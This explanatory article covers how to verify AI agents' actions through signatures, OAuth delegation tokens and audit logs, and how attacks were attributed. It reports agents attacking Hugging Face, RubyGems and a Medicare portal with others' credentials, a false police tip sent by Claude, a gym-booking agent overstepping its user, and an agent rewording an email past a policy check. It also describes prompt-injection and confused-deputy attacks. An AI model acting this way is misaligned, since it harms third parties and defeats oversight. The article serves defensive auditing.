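# Verifying AI actions: authorization, provenance and audit trails

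## What has to be proved about an AI action?

Verifying an AI action means establishing, after the fact, which AI system acted, who permitted it, and whether anyone has since altered the result or the record. The subject borrows from computer security, financial auditing and law. It has become pressing with the spread of AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools that let them carry out tasks in several steps as well as answer questions. An agent may edit a file, send an email or prepare a bank transfer. In August 2026, the software company Coupa reported that one of its agents had prepared 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks of use, though a person or a separate system still had to release the money, according to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*.

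In a hypothetical case, a finance officer asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice of 4,800 euros, and the agent replies that it has done so. A month later the supplier sends a reminder. The officer looks up the transfer and finds that the money went to an account that does not belong to the supplier.

Several explanations fit these facts. A fraudster may have changed the account number on the invoice before it arrived. Someone may have stolen the agent's key and sent the transfer from another machine. The agent may have got a digit wrong, or the officer may have approved the wrong account. Someone inside the firm may have edited the payment order and then altered the log to hide the change. To tell these apart, an investigator has to find out which system acted, who authorized the action, and whether anyone altered the output or the record.

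Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. If the bank can show that the transfer carried the agent's own key, that points to the agent but does not show whether the officer had allowed a payment to that account. A record that the officer approved 4,800 euros for the supplier does not show that this agent made the transfer, since another program with a copy of the key could have made it. And a log that nobody has altered since the day of payment may still contain a false line, if the agent itself wrote "approved by finance officer" and nobody else recorded the approval.

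*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that requires a grant for every external email with an attachment. A grant is a recorded permission that a person approves beforehand and that names the recipient and the file. Three parties keep records: the agent, the server that issues the grants, and the gateway that delivers the mail. For one email, all three records agree, and the email met the policy. For another, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation under the user's account and the gateway delivered the message, but the server held no grant. If the server's log is complete, that email broke the policy despite the logged confirmation, though Zhao adds that the user may still have meant to send it. In another case, the agent's log passes its cryptographic checks and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the same account. The agent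 may have sent the extra email outside its logged path, or a person may have used the account.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) start with an agent whose email disclosed information it should not have. They ask what happened, whether the action complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. They list five conditions for a defensible answer and argue that each can fail while the others hold. They also argue that the other four rest on trustworthy evidence, which is a good reason to consider separately whether the evidence has been altered.

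The payment can still be wrong even when all three questions have sound answers. If the officer approved an out-of-date account number and the agent paid that account, the investigator will find the expected system, a valid approval and an unaltered record, but the 4,800 euros will have gone to the wrong account. The firm will then know to check its supplier file rather than look for a thief. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* predicts that the biggest financial risk from agents will come from ones that do exactly what they have permission to do. That is a forecast rather than a count of losses, but it describes this case well.

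Permission can also be vaguer than either side supposed. In August 2026 ABC News reported that an AI assistant had changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. A notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, points out that the agent completed the requested task in a way the user had not explicitly approved, and that it could not undo what it had done. The user had asked for an outcome, and a record of that request alone cannot establish whether it covered the steps the agent took.

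All this goes beyond what most people associate with provenance, the record of where an output came from and what happened to it on the way. *Trust by design* (Wee, 2026) argues that deepfakes led the public response to concentrate on watermarks and media authentication. Those tools suit a finished picture or recording. With an agent, Wee writes, the question becomes what the system did and under whose authority, so attention has to widen from the authenticity of media to accountability for a chain of actions and permissions. Authenticity still matters, though, because if a fraudster doctored the invoice, the fake document was the whole problem.

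### How an agent works

An agent works in a loop. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes systems that take instructions, fetch further context based on them, process the results, perhaps act, and return a response. The software may call the model many times in the process.

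In the invoice example, the officer types the request. Software around the model passes that text to the model, along with the firm's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns a tool call, a single request to outside software, in this case to open the invoice. The surrounding software opens the invoice and adds its contents to the model's next input. Another tool call might look up the supplier's details, and a later one prepares a transfer with an amount and an account number. The payment system returns a result, and the model writes the reply "Paid". The model only produces text throughout, and other software turns that text into a transfer.

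When an agent pays an invoice, the account number may have come from the invoice, the supplier file, an old email, the agent's stored memory or a model error, and the bank's entry looks the same in every case. It may also have come from a prompt injection, which is text planted in material the agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction. A line of white text on a white page announcing new bank details might be enough.

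Record-keeping for people relies on each login standing for a person who can be questioned later. With a fixed program, an investigator can usually reproduce an action by running the same input again. Neither method works reliably for agents. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, describes people handing their own logins to agents as a common pattern. If a bank officer does this, the bank's log names the officer for something the software did, and the officer can plausibly deny it. The log then lacks what security specialists call non-repudiation, which means that a party cannot credibly deny its own action.

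Running the agent again may not help either. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that agents may act differently on prompts that appear identical. Agents can also start other agents to do parts of a task without the operator seeing, and leave logs so long and repetitive that the useful lines are hard to find. Even a tidy log can mislead by leaving out a step. Nian and colleagues imagine a log that shows an agent reading customer records and sending an email. It omits that a policy check had blocked the first version, that the agent had reworded it, and that a person had approved the second attempt. An auditor cannot tell from this log whether the agent followed the rule or got around it.

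### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Most of the technical methods for checking such records rest on a few cryptographic tools, and the invoice is enough to explain them.

A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if any part of the data changes. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. If the firm hashes the invoice on arrival and stores the hash safely, anyone can hash the file again a month later and compare the two strings. Changing one digit of the account number produces a string that looks nothing like the old one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different invoice with the same hash. A match therefore shows that the file is the one the firm hashed. It doesn't show who wrote the invoice or whether the account number was ever right. If the fraudster altered the invoice before it arrived, the altered version would still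 match. A person who can edit both the file and the stored hash can also defeat the check by replacing both.

A digital signature also links the invoice to a key. The supplier's software signs the invoice with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if someone altered the account number in transit, so a signature would have exposed that version of the fraud. A successful check shows that someone with access to the secret key signed exactly this content, but not that the key's rightful owner used it or that the supplier's clerk typed the correct account number.

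The bank also needs to know whose key it is, because a fraudster can make a pair of keys and attach the supplier's name to them. A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer, that a given public key belongs to a given name or system, usually for a limited time. Anyone who relies on the certificate is trusting the issuer's checks. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes how SPIRE issues such credentials to running software. SPIRE first checks properties of the process that asks, such as its user account on the machine and the hash of its software package, so that a rogue program on the same computer cannot get another program's certificate just by asking for it. The bank can then be fairly sure which process it is communicating with, but the certificate gives it no information about the request that the process will send next.

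Prompt injection is the clearest example of that limit. Otsuka and colleagues describe a case in which planted text takes over an agent mid-session. The agent's token (the digital pass it presents) still carries a correct signature, the hash of the model still matches, and every other check succeeds while the agent follows an attacker's instructions. In the invoice example, an attacker could steal the 4,800 euros even if the cryptography worked perfectly.

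The same tools protect logs, but many logs lack them. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for signed permissions, argues that ordinary application logs are of little use in a dispute because they are changeable, unsigned and incomplete. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a separate component that signs or refuses each of the agent's requests to outside services and writes one record as it does so. The record names the agent, the person under whose mandate it worked, the action, the target and the outcome, and the component signs it with a key that the agent does not hold. The design is tamper-evident, so later changes are possible but can be detected. In the invoice case, such a record would provide evidence on all three questions, but it would not show whether the account on the invoice was the supplier's.

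### Authentication and authorization

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorization establishes whether the requester may do what it asks. When an agent asks a bank to transfer money, the bank authenticates the agent by checking its key. The transfer is authorized only if the agent has permission to send that amount to that account.

Systems that check the first and assume the second are open to a familiar attack. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to make the agent change contracts and approve payments. Because the actions run under a trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate and the attack is discovered late. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy,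 meaning a program that someone has induced to use powers they lack themselves.

Delegation helps show that an action was authorized, but it is not enough to prove it. A principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, gives the agent limited authority to act under the agent's own identity. The officer might delegate the payment of supplier invoices up to 5,000 euros. Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, argues that authentication and delegation may both be necessary, but that neither suffices to show that a specific request is authorized. The proof would have to link the agent, the request, the circumstances and the rule that the request satisfies. Our transfer is under the officer's limit. But if the firm also restricts agents to paying accounts in the supplier file, and this account was not there, the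 payment was unauthorized even though the agent had a valid delegation.

The holder of a permission is also distinct from the person who answers for it. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) separates the two in its design for financial records. A key can show which credential was used, while other fields name a human owner, the body that approved the mandate and the date of the mandate's next review. *How to Count AIs* (2026) takes a legal approach to a similar goal. If a wire transfer carries a signature that can be traced through each delegation to a master key and a human principal, outsiders such as a court can check the authorization without deciding whether the same agent existed from one moment to the next. This works only as long as the keys stay under the control of the people authorized to hold them.

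### Four levels of identity

Even the question "which system acted?" has more than one correct answer. An investigator could name the model, the firm's payment agent, or the copy of that agent running on a particular server at 10:02. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four levels at which an AI system can have an identity, and warn that confusing them leads people to apply the wrong remedy.

| Level | What it identifies | Typical evidence | What it could help explain about the invoice |
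|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained system: its learned weights, its architecture and its training history | A hash of the weights; a published description of the model | Whether a particular version tends to misread scanned digits |
| Configured agent | One set-up of a model, with its instructions and tools | A hash of the instructions; a description of the agent | Whether someone had changed the payment instructions |
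| Running process | One execution on a particular machine | A short-lived certificate | Whether the transfer came from the firm's own server |
| Delegated authority | What a principal has allowed | A signed token with a stated scope | Whether the officer's permission covered this payment |

The levels change at different speeds. A model stays the same until someone retrains it, and two firms that run the same weights are running the same model, even if their agents behave differently. The configured agent is less stable because people can edit its instructions and planted text can override them during use. For this reason, Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related weaknesses at this level. A single configuration may also run as thousands of processes at once. If they all present the same key, it can be traced to the firm but not to the process that sent the money.

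In practice the trail often stops even earlier. Otsuka and colleagues cite an industry survey in which only 21.9 percent of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6 percent ran them on shared keys. In a firm that uses shared keys, the bank's record of our transfer might match any program that held the key, and an outsider such as the supplier would have even less evidence.

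Delegated authority differs in kind from the rest, as Otsuka and colleagues point out. Models, agents and processes are things that can be identified, and any of them can carry authority. They list it separately because, when one agent passes a task to a second and the second to a third, no standard in production use lets the recipient verify the whole chain back to the person who started it. If the officer's agent had handed the invoice to a specialist payment agent, the bank might know which process sent the 4,800 euros and still be unable to connect the payment to the officer's request.

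## How can an outsider tell which AI system acted?

The bank in the invoice example knows which customer's account the money left. An outsider often has less information, perhaps a network address, a browser name and a login, any of which may belong to someone else. In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic acted on other organisations' computers without permission. The victims could not tell whose agents they were, and for a time the developers did not know either.

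### Tracing four incidents

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had attacked its systems. OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack during an internal cybersecurity test, yet OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates this inquiry to 17 July, while Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists it under 16 July.

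On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual identity-related requests inside the company's research network. Staff tied the activity to a run of the test but saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day, they found Hugging Face login credentials in files from an account at another company, which the agents had used for storage. When they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, it said it had already replaced two of them after its own breach, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July, about a week after the attack had ended.

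The matching credentials might not have been enough, since two unrelated intruders can find the same leaked password. The server name and the storage account made coincidence much less likely. Hugging Face already had both, but the two companies made the link only when they compared evidence. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and reports that two outside research organisations later examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request.

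An attack on RubyGems, a public library of software packages for the Ruby programming language, took four months to trace. On 11 May, agents began flooding the library with malicious packages, and RubyGems suspended new sign-ups for several days. On 11 September, outside researchers published evidence that the agents were OpenAI's, and OpenAI confirmed it (Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*).

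The researchers, from the non-profit Nightingale Collective, used evidence from the packages. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or author field, and the code looked machine-written. The agents had also fetched 49 of the same files as a group of agents that had taken over a little-known German wiki. In addition, 1,397 packages mentioned a web service that the wiki agents had used heavily.

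Some of these clues are much stronger than others. Anyone can type "oai" into an author field, and any attacker with access to a model can produce machine-written code. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds the resemblance to the wiki attack the most convincing, because OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. An imitator could not have copied the method from the researchers' report on the wiki, since the packages date from May and the report came out in September. Even so, the attribution to OpenAI was a strong inference until the company checked its own records.

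The researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told the community it was responsible for the attack. If so, Willison writes, either the company could not find the attack in its logs even after the July incident, or it had found it and kept quiet. OpenAI's statement, which cited a review of its agents' activity, does not make clear which happened.

Services Australia, which runs the Medicare health scheme, learned of an intrusion from OpenAI. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review covering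 "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September through an inbox for public tips, and staff noticed the message the following afternoon. According to OpenAI, the agent had not needed an account or password, so the agency had no login to trace.

A smaller case involved the Philadelphia police. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In July, one version had sent a false tip to a police site about unsolved murders. The tip was labelled as spam, and according to Fortune the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". As in Australia, the victim depended on the developer to search its own records and contact them.

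### Browser names and network addresses

A program that requests a web page usually sends a short line of text, the user-agent string, that names the browser or tool making the request, such as Chrome or a search engine's crawler. The site cannot check whether the name is true. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft standard by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, points out that anyone can send another program's name. It adds that an agent may have an innocent reason to do so, since one that works through an ordinary browser may need to present itself as that browser for pages to display properly.

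The network address is harder to fake because the site's reply has to reach it, but it often identifies a cloud company rather than the agent's operator, since most agents run on rented cloud servers. An operator can publish a list of the addresses its agent uses, but the list is weak evidence of who is renting those machines on a given day. An operator can also buy its own block of addresses, but this is expensive, and the addresses may have a bad reputation from a previous owner.

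Agents can also send their traffic through someone else's machine. In the July incident, an OpenAI agent took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and used it to relay requests. An investigator who traced those requests by their network address would have reached Modal's customer.

An operator could avoid both problems by agreeing on a secret password with every site its agents visit. Meunier and Major consider this impractical beyond a few partnerships. The password also becomes less secure with each added site, because each site holds another copy that a thief could steal.

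### Signed web requests

Signatures can avoid the need for prior agreement. In October 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group called Web Bot Auth. IESG's *WG Action* (2025) charters the group to standardise how automated programs prove to websites which company or product they belong to. The group builds on HTTP Message Signatures, an existing standard for signing chosen parts of a web request. Meunier and Major's draft describes the procedure.

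1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the secret key and publishes the public key in a directory, normally at a fixed web address under its own domain name.
2. When the agent makes a request, its software signs at least the name of the site or the full address of the page. The signature also covers the address of the directory, the time of signing, an expiry time and a hash of the public key.
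3. The agent sends the request with three extra lines. They hold the signature, a list of what it covers and the address of the directory.
4. The site fetches the directory, or uses a recent copy, picks the key whose hash matches and checks the signature.
5. If the check succeeds, the site can record the directory's address as the agent's identifier, and can limit or block that address as it would a network address.

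The directory address is unverified until the site completes the fourth step. The site also has to record which directory each key came from. An attacker could sign a request with a key that the site once fetched from the attacker's own directory, but name a well-known firm's directory in the request. A site that looks up keys by their hash alone will find the key, accept the signature and attribute the request to the firm. The firm can't notice, because the site never contacts its directory.

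What a successful check proves about an action depends on what the agent signed. If the payment agent signs only the name of the bank's website, anyone who obtains the request can reuse the signature on a different request to that site until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. The agent can also limit reuse to a single page address by signing that address as well.

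The signature covers the content of a form, such as an amount and an account number, only if the agent also sends a hash of that content and signs the hash. The draft makes this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and hashing everything would slow it down. The hash matters to an auditor because without it, the signature would show that the firm's agent had contacted the bank, but not that it had entered 4,800 euros or the fraudulent account number.

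An operator can change its keys without losing its identity, because its directory address stays the same. But the draft has no way to revoke a stolen key immediately. The operator can only remove the key from the directory, and a site may keep accepting it until the site's stored copy of the directory expires. Operators also routinely delete old keys, so a site that wants to recheck a signature a year later must keep its own copy of the key and a record of where and when it fetched the key.

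Meunier and Major state that even a valid signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorized the request. It does not identify the model either. Of the four levels of identity that Otsuka and colleagues distinguish, it comes closest to identifying the configured agent, but only if the operator gives each agent a separate key and directory, as the draft recommends. The group's charter excludes authentication of the human user, so the user's permission must be conveyed by other means, such as the delegation tokens covered in the next section.

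The standard is also unfinished. The charter set a target of April 2026 for a complete specification, but the Meunier and Major draft did not become a working-group document until 1 September.

### Registries and agent IDs

If a directory address belongs to a company the site's owner has never heard of, a valid signature lets the site recognise the same agent on its next visit but doesn't establish who runs it. The Web Bot Auth group therefore plans a second standard for sharing more information about an agent and its operator. One proposal before the IETF combines a registry with a "card" that describes the agent.

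The registry would list the addresses of key directories, not the keys themselves. A site would fetch each key from the operator's own directory, so whoever compiles the list could not substitute a false key for a genuine operator's. But the compiler could list an impostor's directory under a familiar company's name, so a site that relies on the list is trusting the compiler to have checked who runs each directory. The charter also rules out tracking or assigning reputations to particular agents, so a site will not be able to use the standard to find out whether an agent has behaved badly elsewhere.

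Some proposals for agent IDs go further and tie the identifier to a person or company that can answer for the agent. *How to Count AIs* proposes that each signature lead back through a series of delegations to a human principal. Meunier and Major accept that, in their own design, an operator can drop one directory address and start again under another. Tracing signatures to a principal would address this weakness, but only if somebody checked the principal's identity at registration and sites turned away agents that had no ID. Turning those agents away would give a lot of power to whoever issues the IDs, a problem that a later section discusses.

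An outsider can also use an ID to trace an action only as far as the operator. If the agent in the Medicare portal had presented an ID, Services Australia could have called OpenAI in June. OpenAI would still have had to find the right run among billions, unless its systems had recorded which run used the ID at that moment.

### Why shared passwords defeat these methods

If a finance officer gives an agent the firm's bank password and lets it work in the officer's own browser, the bank receives an accurate login, network address and browser name. The agent sends no signature, but neither does the officer when logging in personally, so the bank can't reliably tell the two apart from its data alone. A registry doesn't help, because the agent has presented nothing to look up.

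Before the July incident, many of OpenAI's research agents shared one credential for Artifactory, the internal store where they got software packages, so the credential alone could not show which agent had logged in. OpenAI began removing the shared credential from new work in early July, after agents had taken control of the store. At Hugging Face, the agents used credentials that real users had accidentally exposed online, so a search of the login records there would have led first to those users.

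A signature is also weaker evidence of who sent a message when the sender and receiver share a secret, as some signing methods require. The receiver can use the secret to check messages but could also use it to forge them, so neither side can prove to a court which of them wrote a given message. Meunier and Major forbid such methods in their protocol because shared secrets make auditing difficult, and they recommend a separate pair of keys for each automated program.

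### Amazon v. Perplexity

An American lawsuit concerns Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. Comet's built-in Assistant can browse and buy on Amazon through the user's account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the store. Perplexity then declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

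Amazon says Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by agents but later brought it back disguised as the Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorized access to computers, and a similar California law.

Amazon argues that a customer's consent is not enough, because a store may decide which other businesses it deals with. In September 2026, its spokesperson said that shopping agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions" about taking part (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). She compared them to food delivery apps, which in her view owe restaurants the same openness. On this argument, a store must be able to identify agents, because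 it cannot refuse one that it mistakes for a customer.

Perplexity answers that the customer is shopping and the Assistant is the customer's tool. According to Shepparton News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, Perplexity called the suit a "bald attempt" to stop Amazon's users from using Comet, and said Amazon objects because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Perplexity in court. It argues that users operate the Assistant, so Perplexity itself does not access Amazon's computers.

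Perplexity's remark about advertising concerns Amazon's motives and does not rule out a site's legitimate interest in knowing what is visiting it. But Amazon did want the identifying string in order to block the Assistant, so Perplexity had an obvious reason to withhold it. A rule could require agents to identify themselves while limiting a site's freedom to refuse them. Auditors would then have a record of which agent made a request, whether or not the site accepted it.

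The courts have so far addressed a narrower question. On 9 March 2026 a district judge temporarily barred the Assistant from the store. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge found Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission, whatever the users had allowed. On 4 August a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, overturned the ban, holding that the users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", the judges wrote in a passage quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* on Eric Goldman's blog. They limited the ruling to the evidence before them and set no broader principle about agents, Retail Insight Network reported. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place.

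For now, the August decision settles that, under the anti-hacking law, the customer is the one who "accessed" the site. But if a customer later disputes an order, Amazon still needs to know whether the customer or the Assistant chose the product, and the decision does not help with that.

Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law. Constantin reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Amazon had also just blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, complaining that it does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' passwords. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent uses stored logins without being able to see them. That may protect the password, but Muse still logs in to Amazon as the customer.

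In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, the district judge dismissed some of Amazon's claims but let those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The judge was deciding only which claims could continue, so the courts have not yet settled whether an agent must identify itself.

### Agents that do not identify themselves

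Even a clear legal duty would not cover agents that act without their operators' knowledge, as OpenAI's did. Signed requests have the same gap by design. The Web Bot Auth charter excludes techniques for distinguishing bots that don't take part from other visitors, and Meunier and Major write that their protocol is the wrong choice for an agent that does not want to identify itself. They also warn sites against drawing conclusions from a missing signature. Most web requests are unsigned, so a missing signature does not show whether the sender is a person or a machine, or whether they have something to hide.

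Hugging Face would have been no better off in July if OpenAI had signed every request from its public products. The agents were using other people's credentials and, at times, another company's server, and nothing would have obliged them to add a signature. An outsider then has to rely on traces, some of which an attacker can plant. For example, a rival could have put "oai" in a package name to embarrass OpenAI. Faking a match with something the victim had never published, such as the particular credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, would have been far harder.

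Both sides can find such a match only if they have kept records and are willing to compare them. OpenAI and Hugging Face made the link within a day of comparing theirs. The researchers who studied RubyGems had only the packages and their resemblance to an earlier attack, so they needed OpenAI to confirm their suspicion. If OpenAI had kept no logs or had declined to answer, the researchers could not have proved their suspicion, even though it was well supported.

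## How does a person pass authority to an AI agent?

The bank can tell from a signed request whose agent is contacting it, but it also has to know what the finance officer has allowed that agent to do. In impersonation, the agent uses the officer's login and the bank treats it as the officer. In delegation, the agent presents a token, a signed digital pass that names both the agent and the officer whose authority it is using.

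An agent can impersonate a person without having their password. NIST points out that an agent installed on someone's computer often runs under that person's account, with all of their access. If that person can approve transfers of 50,000 euros, so can the agent, even if its task is to pay one invoice for 4,800 euros.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, argues that delegation should replace impersonation. With delegation, the officer can give the agent only part of their own authority, and can withdraw it without changing their own account.

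### Paying the invoice with OAuth

Most delegation on the web uses the OAuth 2.0 standard. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) gives the typical example of a traveller who lets an online calendar read an itinerary from an airline's website. An agent can take the calendar's place. In the invoice example, the bank would run an authorization server, which issues tokens, and a payment service, which accepts them.

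1. The firm registers the agent with the authorization server, which records an ID and a public key for it.
2. When the agent needs to pay, its software sends the officer's browser to the bank's website with a request for a particular permission. The officer logs in there, reads the request and consents. The agent never handles the password.
3. The server sends a one-time code back through the browser. The agent exchanges the code for an access token, and in doing so proves that it is the registered agent and that it started this request.
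4. The agent sends the transfer order and the token to the payment service. The service checks the server's signature on the token. It then checks that the token is meant for this service, has not expired and permits this transfer.
5. After the expiry time, the service rejects the token. For longer tasks, the server may also have issued a refresh token, which lets the agent fetch new access tokens without asking the officer again.
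6. If the officer withdraws consent, the server stops issuing tokens to the agent.

Withdrawal may not take effect at once. A payment service that checks only the signature and the expiry time will keep accepting an old token until it expires. It can avoid this by checking every token with the server, which takes time, or by subscribing to a feed of revocations. Otsuka and colleagues describe one such feed, the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol, which alerts subscribing services as soon as the server withdraws access. The firm should also delete the registration of an agent it no longer uses. South warns that revoking access alone may leave the registration in place, and an attacker could exploit it later.

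The token itself is a short list of fields. The table compares a broad token with one issued for this invoice alone.

| Field | What it records | Broad token | Token for this invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whose authority the agent is using | The finance officer | The finance officer |
| Actor | Which agent is using it | The invoice agent | The invoice agent |
| Audience | Which service may accept the token | The bank's payment service | The bank's payment service |
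| Scope | What the agent may do | "Payments" | Pay this supplier's account up to 4,800 euros, once |
| Expiry | When the token stops working | In 90 days | In ten minutes |

Basic OAuth does not require a separate actor field. South recommends "on-behalf-of" tokens, which always identify both the person who gave the authority and the agent using it, so that the payment service can log both.

The officer doesn't sign anything in this procedure. The payment service accepts the token because it trusts the authorization server's signature, so the token is the server's record that the officer consented. If the officer later denies consenting in a dispute with the bank, that record is evidence the bank itself produced. The bank would also need its records of the login and of what the consent page showed.

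### Limiting the permission to one payment

A scope is usually a short label whose meaning the service has fixed in advance. An agent with the scope "payments" could pay any account, up to the bank's limit for the officer. NIST explains that concern about coarse scopes led to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth. With this extension, the agent's request contains a structured description of the action, including details such as the currency, the maximum amount, the supplier's name and the account number. The officer sees these details on the consent page, and the server copies them into the token. The payment service then checks the transfer against each detail. It would reject a transfer of 4,900 euros, or one of 4,800 euros to a different account.

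To enforce "once", the payment service has to record that the agent has used the token, because the agent could otherwise present it again. South recommends limiting the number of uses because an expiry time is a poor limit for software that works so fast. In ten minutes, an agent with a reusable token could make hundreds of payments of 4,800 euros. With a limit of one use, the firm can lose at most 4,800 euros, even if the officer's revocation arrives late.

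A narrow token can still authorize the fraud. Suppose the fraudster changed the account number on the invoice and the agent copied that number into its request. If the officer consents without noticing, the token will permit payment only to the fraudster's account. The restriction protects the firm only if the account number comes from a reliable source, such as the supplier file.

Passing authority to an agent also requires turning an ordinary instruction into fields that software can check. South and Marro's paper proposes that a language model draft the rules, that the user correct and approve them, and that conventional software enforce them. In its example, a user tells an agent that it may read and write in the "projectAlpha" folders but must stay out of the financial folders. The model turns this instruction into a list of permitted and forbidden folders for the user to review.

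South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks from limits on resources such as files and accounts, and recommend building on the resource limits. Resource limits hold even if someone has deceived the agent, because the agent does not interpret them. For example, a payment service cannot enforce the task limit "Pay our suppliers' genuine invoices", because it cannot check whether an invoice is genuine, but it can restrict payments to accounts in the supplier file.

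Narrow permissions mean more requests for consent, and the officer may be away when one arrives. With an extension called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, the agent can send its request to the authorization server, which asks the officer for consent on a phone. The agent can do other work while it waits. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that people could keep up with the requests autonomous agents would make. A firm therefore has to choose which actions need fresh consent and which a standing rule can cover.

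### Stolen tokens

An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. The signature shows that the bank's server issued the token but does not tie it to the agent's machine. NIST warns that firms often leave tokens and keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. If a thief copied a reusable token from a log at 10:05, the thief could use it until it expired at 10:12, and the bank's record would still name the officer as the subject and the invoice agent as the actor. A bearer token's actor field therefore shows which agent the server issued the token to, but someone else may have used it.

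For the same reason, an audit log should not contain working tokens. The auditor needs only each token's fields and a reference number, which are useless to a thief.

Proof of possession makes a copied token much less useful. Otsuka and colleagues describe one method, DPoP, in which the agent creates a pair of keys and the server ties the token to the public one. The agent signs a fresh proof with its secret key for every request, and the payment service checks both the proof and the token. A thief who has copied only the token can't produce the proof. FAPI, a stricter version of OAuth for banking and other high-risk services, requires tokens tied to their holder by DPoP or a similar method, along with strict records of consent, according to South.

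The bank can then be more confident that the agent named in the token sent the request. But a DPoP proof covers the web address and the time, but not the contents of the order, such as the amount. It also doesn't protect against an intruder who controls the agent's machine and can use the secret key there, or against prompt injection, since a deceived agent still signs with its own key.

A firm can also keep credentials away from the agent. Otsuka and colleagues describe "token vaults", which store the credentials and give the agent only a reference. The vault either calls the bank or gives the agent a short-lived token for that one call. An attacker who tricks the agent into revealing everything it has gets nothing that can be used elsewhere. The bank may see only the vault, so the firm must keep the vault's log to know which agent asked for the payment.

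### Chains of agents

Suppose the officer's agent gives the invoice to a specialist payment agent. If the officer's agent forwards its own token, the payment agent receives all of its authority, and the payment appears in the bank's log under the wrong agent's name. The officer's agent should pass on only the authority that the payment agent needs, a principle called scope attenuation. If the officer's agent may pay any supplier up to 5,000 euros, the payment agent might receive authority to pay this supplier 4,800 euros. The bank should also be able to trace that authority back to the officer.

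OAuth's token exchange extension handles this. The payment agent sends the authorization server the token it received, along with proof of its own identity, and asks for one with narrower permissions. In the new token, the officer is still the subject and the payment agent is the actor. The server can list the officer's agent inside the actor field as an earlier actor. Under the standard, a service must ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a request, so the list is only for auditors. Its reliability depends on the server that wrote it.

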